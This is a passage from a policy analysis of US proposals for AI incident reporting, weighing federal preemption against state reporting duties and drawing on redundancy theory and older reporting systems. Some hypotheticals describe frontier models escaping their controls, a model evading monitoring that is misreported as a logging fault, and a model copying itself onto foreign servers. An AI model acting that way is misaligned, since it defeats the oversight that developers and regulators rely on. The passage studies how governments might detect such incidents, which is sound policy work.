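If only the incident rules were compared, the floor could remove all three state duties, because even the original bill covers more incidents than the states do and matches their shortest deadline. The revised bill would apparently be even stricter.

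The states' best reply would be that a second recipient is itself a protection, because a report sent to two offices is less likely to go unread. But a court that accepted this would have to let almost any state filing duty survive the federal floor, however weak the duty, since each adds a recipient. Trahan will need to specify in her bill whether she wants that result.

States could also make their rules stricter to stay above the federal floor. California is already considering a wider definition of reportable incidents. If it also set a 48-hour deadline, its rule would clearly be more protective than a 72-hour federal rule, and a developer would have to file twice.

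### Effects on the deeming clauses

Each proposal changes what the state deeming clauses can do.

| Proposal | State duty to report incidents | State deeming clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably barred for three years | Little use until the ban expires |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Not displaced by the limit on states' use of reports | Usable, though New York and Illinois would probably reject a seven-day deadline |
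| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Barred, unless "new" spares existing laws | No use, because no state duty remains |
| FRONTIER Act as Trahan would revise it | Survives where it is more protective | The main way to avoid filing twice |

Under the revised bill, however, a deeming clause would help only when a state's rule is slightly stricter than the federal one. If the state's rule is weaker, the federal floor displaces it, so there is no state rule left to satisfy. If it is much stricter, it survives, but the state can't accept the federal rule in its place because the two aren't "substantially equivalent".

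If California adopted the 48-hour deadline and otherwise matched the federal law, Cal OES might decide that the federal 72-hour deadline is close enough. A developer could then report only to Commerce. If California instead required reports within 24 hours and included near misses, Cal OES would have to refuse to accept the federal report in place of its own, and the developer would file with both.

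Even in the first case, Cal OES officials might prefer to let developers file twice. To spare developers the second report, California would have to find its rule substantially equivalent to the federal one, while still arguing that its rule protects people better in order to keep it in force. Both can be true, but a company that wanted to be rid of the California rule would quote the finding of equivalence in court against that argument.

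New York would lose less by accepting the federal rule, because developers would still have to send their reports to DFS, and the state would not rely on the Under Secretary to forward anything.

### Supporters and critics

The June draft's findings justify federal control on the grounds that model development is a matter of "national economic significance and international competitiveness" that needs uniform oversight. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. He urged the House to pass Obernolte's legislation.

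Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued for uniformity at a panel on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said that the real question was whether the country had a harmonized approach, and that preemption was not an objective for its own sake. His examples were differing definitions of AI products and state laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. The FRONTIER Act would not resolve the conflict over age checks, because section 9 preserves state laws that protect minors, including age verification laws. Schruers was also concerned about smaller businesses, but that concern has little to do with a reporting duty that starts at 10^26 operations. His argument supports a much broader bill, which may help explain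 why CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the June draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Rep. Ted Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue", according to Hendrix.

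On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the draft's three-year freeze. Broadband Breakfast reports that they warned the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The FRONTIER Act meets part of this objection by limiting its ban to three subjects. But it does not define "new", and its definition of "developer" includes anyone who owns a model, so companies would still have many points to litigate.

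Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose reporting bill the White House opposed, also objected to the freeze at the December panel, saying that three years is "a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more strongly to the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because its ban never expires. Yet Fiefia would divide responsibilities much as the Act does, leaving catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and subjects such as child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

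It is harder to reconcile with Fiefia's own proposal. He told the panel that he would bring back his bill, which requires companies to report incidents, in the coming session. The original version of section 9 would bar Utah from enforcing such a requirement. Trahan's floor might not preserve it either, because this year's Utah bill allowed 15 days for a report, while the FRONTIER Act allows three.

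Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, told the same panel that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. Courts could then use ordinary conflict preemption to settle any direct disagreements between the laws, without a clause like section 9. For reporting, this would create a strong federal duty and displace very few state ones, because a company can easily obey two laws that each require a report. Butler's approach would therefore keep more recipients and more filings than any other considered here.

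### Prospects after the midterm elections

The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the June package could be recombined for a floor vote in December, Saxena reported. The bill's two authors disagreed on section 9 at the end of November, so a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 looks very unlikely. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again.

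The next Congress will probably favour Trahan's version at first. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, so they will decide which bills reach a vote. But ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so they would need four Republicans. President Trump could then veto the bill. His March framework asked Congress to displace burdensome state laws, and Trahan's floor would protect the strictest of them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, the bill would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

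Trump might sign the original section 9, but a Democratic House is unlikely to pass it. Unless one side concedes, developers will begin 2027 by filing with three states and no federal office.

Moran's bill might be easier to pass, because members can agree that the government should learn of dangerous incidents without agreeing on what to do about state law. Moran co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues describe as a cross-party group of more than two dozen House members that plans to help write AI bills. If Congress passed his bill and left the state reporting duties in place, a developer would have to file one more report for any incident that every law covered.

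## Arguments for one recipient and for several

Under Moran's bill, five American offices could receive the same report, and most of them could look redundant, meaning unnecessary. To engineers, a redundant part is a spare that does the job when another part fails. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether government offices can be spares in the same way.

### Offices as spare parts

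Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) makes the classic argument for redundancy in government. He describes a flight that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought government needed spare capacity too. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error.

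Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* includes a car brake example from Jonathan Bendor, who wrote a book on redundancy in government. If each brake circuit fails one time in ten, two circuits fail together one time in a hundred and three fail together one time in a thousand, provided that a fault in one circuit does not affect the others.

Government offices can also make up for each other's failures. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, imagine that the federal bureau responsible for offshore drilling has stopped enforcing its safety rules properly. A Coast Guard inspection of a rig that both agencies oversee might still find a violation.

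Offices also answer to politicians. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models agencies whose aims may differ from those of the politicians who give them work, and Freeman and Rossi take his results to suggest that a second agency can be worth its cost when aims differ. A federal office under a president who dislikes AI regulation may not look closely for problems in developers' reports. A state office answers to different politicians, and it would keep receiving reports if a president ended the federal reporting duty, as happened to the one created in 2023.

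Competition could also keep offices alert. Freeman and Rossi cite Jacob Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) for the argument that overlapping powers can make agencies compete productively. For example, an official at Cal OES has a good reason to read the reports promptly if they would be embarrassed to see New York spot a pattern first.

The older view favours a single office. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* recounts a debate during the Second World War in which Herman Finer argued that democratic control of government depends on clear lines of command. If one office receives every report and misses a pattern, the legislature knows whom to question, whereas five offices that miss it can each blame the others.

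### Four incidents and three offices

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose four companies' models escape their controls in the same year because of the same flaw. An office can notice the pattern only if it has at least three of the four reports, and an office that has them acts on the pattern half the time.

| Arrangement | Chance that some office has at least three reports | Chance that some office acts |
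|---|---|---|
| One office receives all four reports | 100% | 50% |
| Each report goes at random to one of three offices | 33% | 17% |
| Three offices each receive all four reports | 100% | 87.5% |

The four reports can be distributed among three offices in 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 equally likely ways. In three of these, one office gets all four reports. In another 24, one office gets exactly three, since there are three choices for that office, four for the report that goes elsewhere and two for where it goes. So some office can see the pattern in 27 of the 81 cases, or one in three. That office acts only half the time, so the chance of action is one in six.

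If three offices each receive the full report, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of failing to act, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. The chance that at least one acts is therefore 87.5 percent.

Dividing reports among more offices makes it less likely that any one office will see a pattern. With five offices instead of three, the chance that one of them holds at least three of the four reports falls to about 14 percent. That figure assumes the reports are distributed at random, which real reports would not be. If three of the escaped models were covered only by New York's law, for example, DFS would have all three reports and could still see the pattern.

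Writers on AI incident reporting have mostly worried that nobody has a complete picture of the incidents. In *AI incident reporting*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, Tommy Shaffer Shane calls for a reporting system in the United Kingdom and says that news outlets have recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014. CLTR wants the government to have a central, up-to-date picture of problems and to coordinate its response to major incidents, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank* adds that a central hub could give early warning of larger harms.

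These are good reasons not to divide the reports among offices, but they don't show that only one office should have them, because three offices with complete copies would each have the same overview. The need to coordinate an emergency response is a better reason to put one office in charge, though the others could still keep copies.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) complained that the United States had no concerted policy effort to monitor, document and compile AI incidents. The three state laws have since created several places to send reports, but none makes any office responsible for compiling the reports from all three states.

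### Failures that affect every office

The 87.5 percent figure assumes that the offices fail independently. Scott Sagan challenged such assumptions in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about whether nuclear plants should hire more guards after the September 11 attacks. He first warned of common-mode errors, faults that make every component fail. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage, so damage to that part cut all of them.

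Spare parts can also cause such failures. In Sagan's example, which Farnam Street reproduces, an extra aircraft engine may keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it may also catch fire and destroy them. He assumed for illustration that 40 percent of engine failures would destroy the other engines. Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

Several reporting offices could easily be misled in the same way or miss the same incident. A company that reports an escape to three states will probably send much the same text to each. If that text describes a model's deliberate evasion of monitoring as a logging fault, all three offices will start with the same misleading account. The states also share an injury condition, so an escape that doesn't meet it could go unreported to all three.

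Suppose each office still acts half the time, but in some cases a common cause stops all three from acting. In the remaining cases, each office acts or fails to act independently of the others.

| Share of cases in which a common cause stops all three offices | Chance that at least one office acts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% |

In the second row, each office has to act in 62.5 percent of the remaining 80 percent of cases to keep its overall rate at 50 percent. All three then miss the pattern in about 5 percent of those cases, so at least one acts in 95 percent of them, or about 76 percent of all cases. In the last row, the offices always succeed or fail together, so the two extra offices add nothing.

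Hiring more readers cannot solve this problem. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper on NASA's technical server, points out that redundancy cannot reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. In the second row, even a hundred offices could not raise the chance of action above 80 percent.

Offices would be less likely to miss the same things if they asked developers different questions and employed people with different training. A single form for every government would save developers much of the work of answering different questions, but it would make shared oversights more likely.

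### Leaving the work to another office

Sagan's second warning was that people in a redundant system, unlike spare engines, know about each other and may take less care as a result. A guard, for example, might relax because other guards are on duty. Sagan called this "social shirking". Norman suspects that it contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches had apparently been installed upside down even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews.

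When several offices receive the same report, each may leave it to another. A busy DFS official might assume that Commerce has better engineers and will deal with a difficult report, while Commerce might assume that the state where the company is based will act first. Freeman and Rossi cite Jason Marisam's argument that abdication is the most common result when Congress gives agencies duplicate powers. Marisam was writing about agencies' authority in general, so his argument may not fully apply to reading reports. But a confidential report is unusually easy to neglect, because few people outside the agency would know.

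The damage from shirking depends heavily on the assumptions. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) examined Sagan's model, in which a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn changed one step, so that each additional guard lowered the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, the force never collapsed and became much more effective than it ever was in Sagan's version.

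The same change would reverse the result for the three invented offices. A single office acts half the time. If each additional office lowers that rate by 15 percentage points, three offices each act 20 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one acts is about 49 percent, slightly lower than with one office. If each additional office instead multiplies the rate by 0.85, three offices each act about 36 percent of the time, and the combined chance is 74 percent. Nobody has data showing which formula is closer for offices that read AI reports. Shirking would still have to be severe to cancel the whole benefit of adding offices. If the offices were otherwise independent, each one's rate would have to fall from 50 percent to below about 21 percent.

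People can also be braver when they aren't alone. Bunn notes that guards who expect to be hopelessly outgunned say they would probably run away, so reinforcements might make each guard more willing to fight. A small state office might likewise be more willing to challenge a very rich developer if it knew that another government had the same file.

Bunn's reply was one of several. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* reports that George Apostolakis doubted whether extra guards count as redundancy at all, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job. His point applies well to reporting offices. An office where nobody can tell whether a model's behaviour is dangerous can't back up an office that has such people, even if it receives the same reports, but it might still notice that a company had missed a deadline.

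Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force to test Sagan's three warnings. Common-mode errors made security backfire in the simulation, and shirking wasted effort and made those errors worse. The third problem, that people take more risks when they trust their backups, did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to common-mode errors. A legislature could take such a risk by giving its reporting office only two employees because Washington receives the same reports. The simulation relied on assumed relationships between guards, managers and attackers, so it shows how these problems could interact but not how common they are.

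### Leaks and false alarms

Every extra copy of a confidential report can leak. If each office had a 2 percent chance of a leak in a given year, a figure invented for illustration, and the offices were independent, the chance of at least one leak among three offices would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 percent. Over ten years, that chance would be about 18 percent with one office and 45 percent with three.

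Independence between the offices helps them catch each other's mistakes, but it also raises the chance of a leak. If the three offices used the same flawed software, thieves might steal the reports from all of them in the same week, and the yearly chance of a leak would be closer to 2 percent than to 5.9 percent.

Dividing the reports makes each leak smaller but no rarer, since three offices still have to protect their files.

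Whether full copies are worth the risk depends on how often related incidents occur. In the original example, full copies raise the chance of action by 37.5 percentage points, but only in a year with related incidents. If that is one year in ten, the average gain is 3.75 points a year, while the chance of a leak rises by about 3.9 points every year. The decision would then depend on whether missing a pattern of incidents is worse than leaking a report. Missing a pattern is probably worse if the report is a short incident report. A thief might learn from an internal-use summary which of a company's controls are weakest, so legislators have more reason to limit copies of those summaries.

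A leak at one office could also harm the others, like the engine fire in Sagan's example. If one office leaked a summary, developers' lawyers might cut all later filings to every government down to the legal minimum. All the offices would then know less, including those that had kept their copies safe.

More offices also raise more false alarms. If three offices judge independently and each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking four unrelated incidents for a pattern, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will make the mistake. A false alarm hardly matters if the office only telephones the company, but it matters a great deal if the office can suspend a model, as the Commerce Secretary could under the FRONTIER Act. This is a reason to let several offices read reports but give fewer of them the power to suspend a model.

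### Coordination

The worked example assumes that offices don't communicate with each other. Freeman and Rossi argue that coordination often matters more than the number of agencies, and they dislike the word "redundancy" because it lumps together different arrangements. For example, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do much the same job in enforcing antitrust law, while food safety is split between the Agriculture Department, which covers meat, and the Food and Drug Administration, which covers most other foods. Parallel filing is more like antitrust enforcement if every government gets the same reports, and more like food safety if the laws divide the reports among governments.

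Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, similarly warn against confusing the amount of overlap in agencies' powers with the amount of coordination between the agencies. Three offices with separate files could pool them every week and see as much as one office. If they held identical files instead, they might still never speak, and each would then have to notice the pattern by itself.

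Merging offices doesn't guarantee coordination. After September 11, Congress combined scores of agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, yet Freeman and Rossi report that disputes over drug trafficking and immigration control continued. They think a merger may only move a coordination problem inside a single agency. Within a national AI office, incident reports and internal-use summaries could likewise go to separate units that don't coordinate.

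Freeman and Rossi recommend keeping agencies separate and having the president push them to coordinate through tools such as required consultation, written agreements and joint rules. This solution fits federal agencies much better than a mixture of federal and state ones, because a president can tell Commerce to consult the FBI but cannot order Cal OES to consult DFS. The states would have to agree to cooperate, and their own confidentiality laws might limit what they could share.

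Forwarding helps only if it doesn't depend on the first office noticing the pattern. Suppose a national office receives all four reports and can send copies to two states. If software forwards every report on arrival, the chance that some office acts is again 87.5 percent, assuming the offices act independently. If an official forwards reports only after deciding that they matter, the states hear about the pattern only when the national office has already noticed it, and the chance stays at 50 percent. The FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for forwarding, so the states could lose most of the protection that copies are supposed to provide.

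### Floors and ceilings

The choice between a federal floor and a federal ceiling raises a similar question about whether other lawmakers should be able to act in case Congress writes a bad rule. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that floors and ceilings look like two uses of the same federal power but have very different effects on institutions. Buzbee (2009) explains that companies under a floor often face several lawmakers and overlapping duties. He notes that ceilings have been far less common than floors.

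If Congress forgot to include stolen weights in its definition of an incident, a state could add them if federal law set a floor, but everyone would have to wait for Congress if it set a ceiling. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* defends floors on the ground that extra protection is well worth some loss of uniformity.

Supporters of ceilings can answer that a state's rules may mainly burden people elsewhere, and that a large state such as California could end up setting rules for the whole country. This argument is strongest for product rules, since a manufacturer may have to redesign a product for every customer to satisfy one state. It is weaker for reporting, because a company can send California a longer report without changing what it sends to anyone else. But a developer facing many different definitions of an incident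 would still have a legitimate complaint.

Both sides assume that Congress has set some standard, because floors and ceilings both presuppose federal regulation, as *Null Preemption* (2010) observes. Neither argument therefore supports banning state rules without setting federal ones, as the failed 2025 moratorium would have done.

A federal floor has a mixed effect on pattern detection. States that write their own definitions are less likely to all miss the same kinds of incident. But if only California required reports of near misses, only California would receive them, and offices could miss a pattern that combined near misses with injuries elsewhere. A floor would work better with a duty to copy every report to the other offices. A ceiling could include the same duty, but the copies would contain only the information Congress had required.

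### What a drill could measure

If several offices are equally capable and don't share their files, dividing related reports among them can only reduce the chance that one of them sees a pattern. Sending every report to all of them raises that chance, unless they tend to miss the same patterns or leave the work to each other. Theory is enough to establish both conclusions, but not how often a real office would recognize a pattern or whether its managers would want to act on one.

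Bunn similarly wrote that first principles gave no basis for judging whether a plant already had enough guards, and proposed collecting data from mock attacks. He wanted people independent of the guard force to design the exercises, because guards were unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might shirk.

Governments could test their reporting offices in much the same way. With the agreement of each office's head, an outside team could file four fictional reports of related escapes and record which offices connected them, how long it took and whom they told. The team could send every office all four reports in one drill and split the reports among the offices in another. The staff should not know the date, since Bunn warned that guards who know they are in a test behave less realistically. A few drills could show whether an office that misses the pattern lacks the reports, the expertise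 or the will to use them, though they would not give precise probabilities.

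## What older reporting systems show

No government appears to have run such a drill on an AI reporting office. But factories, banks, hospitals and carmakers have been reporting to governments for decades, some to one office and some to many. Their history is weaker evidence than a drill would be, because each industry usually had one arrangement at a time, so nobody can compare how two arrangements would have handled the same accidents. Most of these systems also handle thousands or millions of reports, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models.

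### Fifty-two federal rules on cyberattacks

Cyberattack reporting is the closest comparison, since a theft of model weights is usually a cyberattack. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent Congress an inventory of the federal rules that require organizations to report attacks. IT Brew's *cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023) says the inventory listed 45 rules in force at 22 agencies and seven more proposed. The law firm Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023) gives the same total of 52.

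All 52 reporting rules are federal, so moving a duty from the states to the federal government doesn't guarantee that companies will report to one office. Congress and the agencies created most of these rules one industry at a time, and could do the same with AI. A company may also have to file with states and foreign regulators.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, describes four differences between the rules that DHS found hard to reconcile:

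- **What counts as an incident.** Some agencies want to hear of a "substantial loss" and others of a "disruption" or a "serious impact".
- **When the report is due.** Deadlines range from "immediately" to the end of the calendar year, and they run from different events.
- **What the report contains.** Some agencies ask about the attacker, for example, and others about how individuals can protect themselves.
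- **How to send it.** Agencies use web portals, file transfers and email.

The three state AI laws largely share definitions and required report contents, but differ on deadlines and where to file. GAO notes that having several reporting channels could help if one agency's system goes down, but makes the data harder to combine. The hypothetical example of three offices left out this drawback of redundancy.

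DHS recommended that agencies adopt a model definition, timeline and form wherever practicable, and assess how best to streamline receiving and sharing reports. It also asked Congress to remove legal barriers, pay for agencies to collect common data, and exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act.

Wiley's *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom* summarizes a later GAO report that found delays, pauses and inactivity in several efforts to align the rules. Agencies had not fully carried out the 2023 recommendations. Agencies that already have their own forms evidently find it hard to give them up. The AI offices in New York and Illinois haven't opened yet, so they could agree on a common form before either creates its own.

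### A law still waiting for its rule

Congress tried to bring order to cyber reporting in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The act covers 16 sectors, including energy, health care and information technology. Companies in those sectors will have to report a substantial attack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. They will have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

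The other agencies keep their own reporting rules, so for many companies CISA will be an extra recipient. To handle the overlap, CIRCIA requires any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident to pass it to CISA within 24 hours, so CISA should end up with a full set of reports even if companies file elsewhere. A company that already reports to another federal agency may also be able to skip the report to CISA.

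JD Supra's *CISA Posts Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Under CIRCIA* explains the conditions for this "substantially similar" exception. Suppose a power company must report an attack to the Energy Department. It can skip the CISA report only if the department requires a report with substantially similar contents and timing, and has signed a sharing agreement with CISA. Without that agreement, the company must file both reports, even if the forms are identical.

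CIRCIA excuses a company from filing a second report only if the two federal agencies have an agreement. California's clause on accepting federal AI reports requires no such agreement, so CIRCIA better protects the agency that doesn't receive the report directly. But a company can't speed up the agreement, and CISA planned to work out the exceptions agency by agency, according to *CISA details plans to establish incident reporting exceptions under proposed rule* (Friedman, 2024). The exception also covers only reports to other federal agencies, so a report to a state would not count.

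Nobody knows yet whether the design works, because no company has had to file under it. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and planned to finalize it by October 2025. It missed that date and a later target of September 2026, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The review was still under way on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the act. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

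If Congress had preempted other cyber-reporting rules on the day it passed CIRCIA, the delay would have left companies with no duty to report to anyone for more than four years. The FRONTIER Act could leave a similar gap until the Commerce Department opened its reporting channel.

Its supporters could fairly reply that CISA had a much harder job. CISA's proposed rule would require about 316,000 organizations to report, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), and the agency had to decide by regulation which organizations to cover and what counted as an incident. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold and definitions in the statute. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act lets the Commerce Department choose which models to cover, so CIRCIA's history is a better guide to how that bill might go than to how the FRONTIER Act might.

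CIRCIA may also close part of a gap in the AI laws. A large AI developer would probably count as a company in the information technology sector, and an intruder who copied its model weights would probably cause a substantial loss of confidentiality, one of the proposed triggers for reporting. The developer would then have 72 hours to report the theft to CISA, even if nobody was hurt. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a model that got past its own company's controls, because CISA wrote the proposal with attacks on computer systems in mind.

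CISA released an improved version of its voluntary form on 9 November. Its questions about attackers' methods use the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary of hacking techniques. MeriTalk reports that this should let CISA connect incidents that might otherwise look unrelated. AI reports have no equivalent vocabulary. California, New York and Illinois ask for "a short and plain statement", so two companies might describe the same thing as a "sandbox escape" and an "unplanned network call", and a reader would have to make the connection.

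### Chemical releases

American factories have sent the same reports to federal and state governments since the 1980s. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, less than two years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The act requires about 21,000 facilities to report the amounts of certain toxic chemicals they release each year to both the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and an official of the state where they operate.

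For years, a factory had to send its state a separate copy of the form. Now, if the state has joined the EPA's data exchange, the factory submits one form online and the exchange delivers it to both the EPA and the state. In other states, the factory still has to send the second copy itself.

The statute still gives the state its own right to the report, and the exchange only saves factories from sending a second copy. If the EPA shut the exchange down, every factory would still have to inform its state. An attorney general who relied on the FRONTIER Act's opt-in would have no such fallback. A state would do better under a law that required developers to report to both governments and let them do so through one portal.

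A copy of a report repeats any errors in the original. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), de Marchi and Hamilton compared factories' reports with readings from air monitors. They found that large reported drops in emissions did not always match the monitor readings, and that the reported figures for lead and nitric acid had a statistically odd pattern that the readings lacked. Identical copies of those reports would have misled both a state and the EPA. The monitors exposed the problem because they provided a different kind of evidence. For AI reports, the closest equivalent to those monitors is Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028.

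The 1986 act treats emergencies differently. A factory with a dangerous leak must immediately notify state and local emergency officials. A separate law, the Superfund act, also requires it to call a national response centre. The separate calls mean a local fire brigade doesn't have to wait for Washington to pass on a message, and a duplicate call is almost no burden on a factory.

An AI emergency may not have an obvious responder, as a fire has the fire brigade. If a developer learns that someone is using its model to make a pathogen, state health and emergency officials need to know quickly. If the model has copied itself onto servers in three countries, a state emergency agency can do very little, and the FBI or CISA could help more. So the case for notifying a state directly is strongest for physical dangers within its borders. The annual chemical totals are also public, so sending them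 to more agencies can't cause a leak, whereas extra copies of an internal-use summary could leak.

### Suspicious payments

Banks that suspected a crime used to have to send forms to several federal agencies, the same problem that AI developers now complain of. In 1994, Congress told the Treasury to name a single recipient as far as practicable, and since April 1996 banks have filed suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. State bank supervisors and police forces can search the reports under agreements with FinCEN.

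The filing of bank reports with FinCEN is the best working example of a system in which one office receives reports and many agencies read them. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), and more than 72 percent said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But GAO also found that FinCEN had no written policy for promoting the reports to agencies without direct access, many of them local police forces. These agencies can request reports but may not know to ask.

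A search database also requires users to know what they are looking for. A detective starts with a name and looks for reports that mention it. Nobody at Cal OES would think to search a federal database for an escape at a company in Texas unless they already suspected one. For AI incidents, a state office would need the system to send it new reports automatically.

FinCEN's experience with leaks is less reassuring. It's a crime to reveal that a bank has filed a suspicious activity report, yet in January 2020 a FinCEN official pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose reports to a journalist. That September, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked reports. Keeping fewer copies leaves fewer places to steal from, but a thief or leaker at a central office can take everything at once. The invented 2 percent leak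 rate in the earlier example doesn't reflect that risk.

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, and no state could read even a small fraction of them if it received its own copies. One person could probably read a year's worth of frontier AI reports in an afternoon. The practical argument for a shared database is therefore much weaker for AI, though keeping related reports in one place would still help.

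### The EU's disputed entry point

The European Union is trying to let companies file one report that reaches many authorities, but its governments disagree on how to do it. The European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 (OTS, *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht*, 2026). It included a single EU-level entry point for reports of cyber and personal-data incidents, which companies now send to different authorities under different laws. The authorities would keep their powers.

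The member states' governments, meeting as the Council, agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to replace the single entry point with one in each member state, which could mean 27 places to file. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* adds that only an information point would remain at EU level, with clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents.

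The Council would also ease reporting by extending the deadline for personal-data breaches from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Nothing has changed for companies yet, because talks with the European Parliament can start only once it has adopted its own position.

The EU's members preferred national portals even though they share a court and a large body of law, and the Commission was not asking them to stop reading the reports. This isn't a direct precedent for American AI reports, but it suggests how hard it will be to persuade governments to give up their own portals. California and New York have less reason to trust the federal government with a portal than Germany has to trust the EU.

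The outcome may matter little to frontier developers, because the package's entry points are for cyber and data incidents, and a developer would apparently still send its AI Act reports to the AI Office. A theft that exposed both model weights and users' personal data could then require one report through a national portal and another to the AI Office.

### Securities notices after preemption

Congress has already displaced state rules on securities while letting the states demand copies of filings. Before 1996, a company raising money across the country might have had to register the same securities in dozens of states, any of which could refuse. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 barred states from registering or reviewing several large classes of securities, including mutual funds and many private sales to wealthy investors.

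For most of those classes, a state may still require copies of whatever the company has filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "solely for notice purposes", and charge a fee. It can also still sue for fraud. For a typical private sale, the company files a short form with the SEC within 15 days of the first sale, then sends it to each state where it has found buyers, usually by a similar deadline. Since 2014, companies have been able to send the form through a website run by the state regulators' association. If a company doesn't file with a state, that state can suspend sales there.

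This gives the states a firmer right than the FRONTIER Act would. The company owes the notice directly to the state, so a slow or unfriendly federal agency can't hold it back, and the state can enforce the duty itself. Congress could use almost the same wording to let any state require a copy of whatever a developer sends to Commerce.

But a state can't ask for anything the SEC hasn't asked for. The private-sale form includes little information about the business behind the offering, and all fifty states have to accept that. An AI law on this model would limit states in the same way as any other federal ceiling. The securities forms are also public, and states collect fees with them. A state that received confidential AI reports without a fee would have to guard them with no money to pay for it.

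### Data-breach laws

Deeming clauses have a longer record in data-breach laws. All fifty states require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data, and many also require a report to the state attorney general. Hospitals and banks have similar duties under federal health and banking rules, so state legislators had to decide how much of their own law to waive. Three states chose quite differently:

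| State | What federal compliance satisfies | What the attorney general still gets |
|---|---|---|
| California | For health organizations, only the rules on what the letter to victims must contain | A sample letter, if more than 500 residents are affected |
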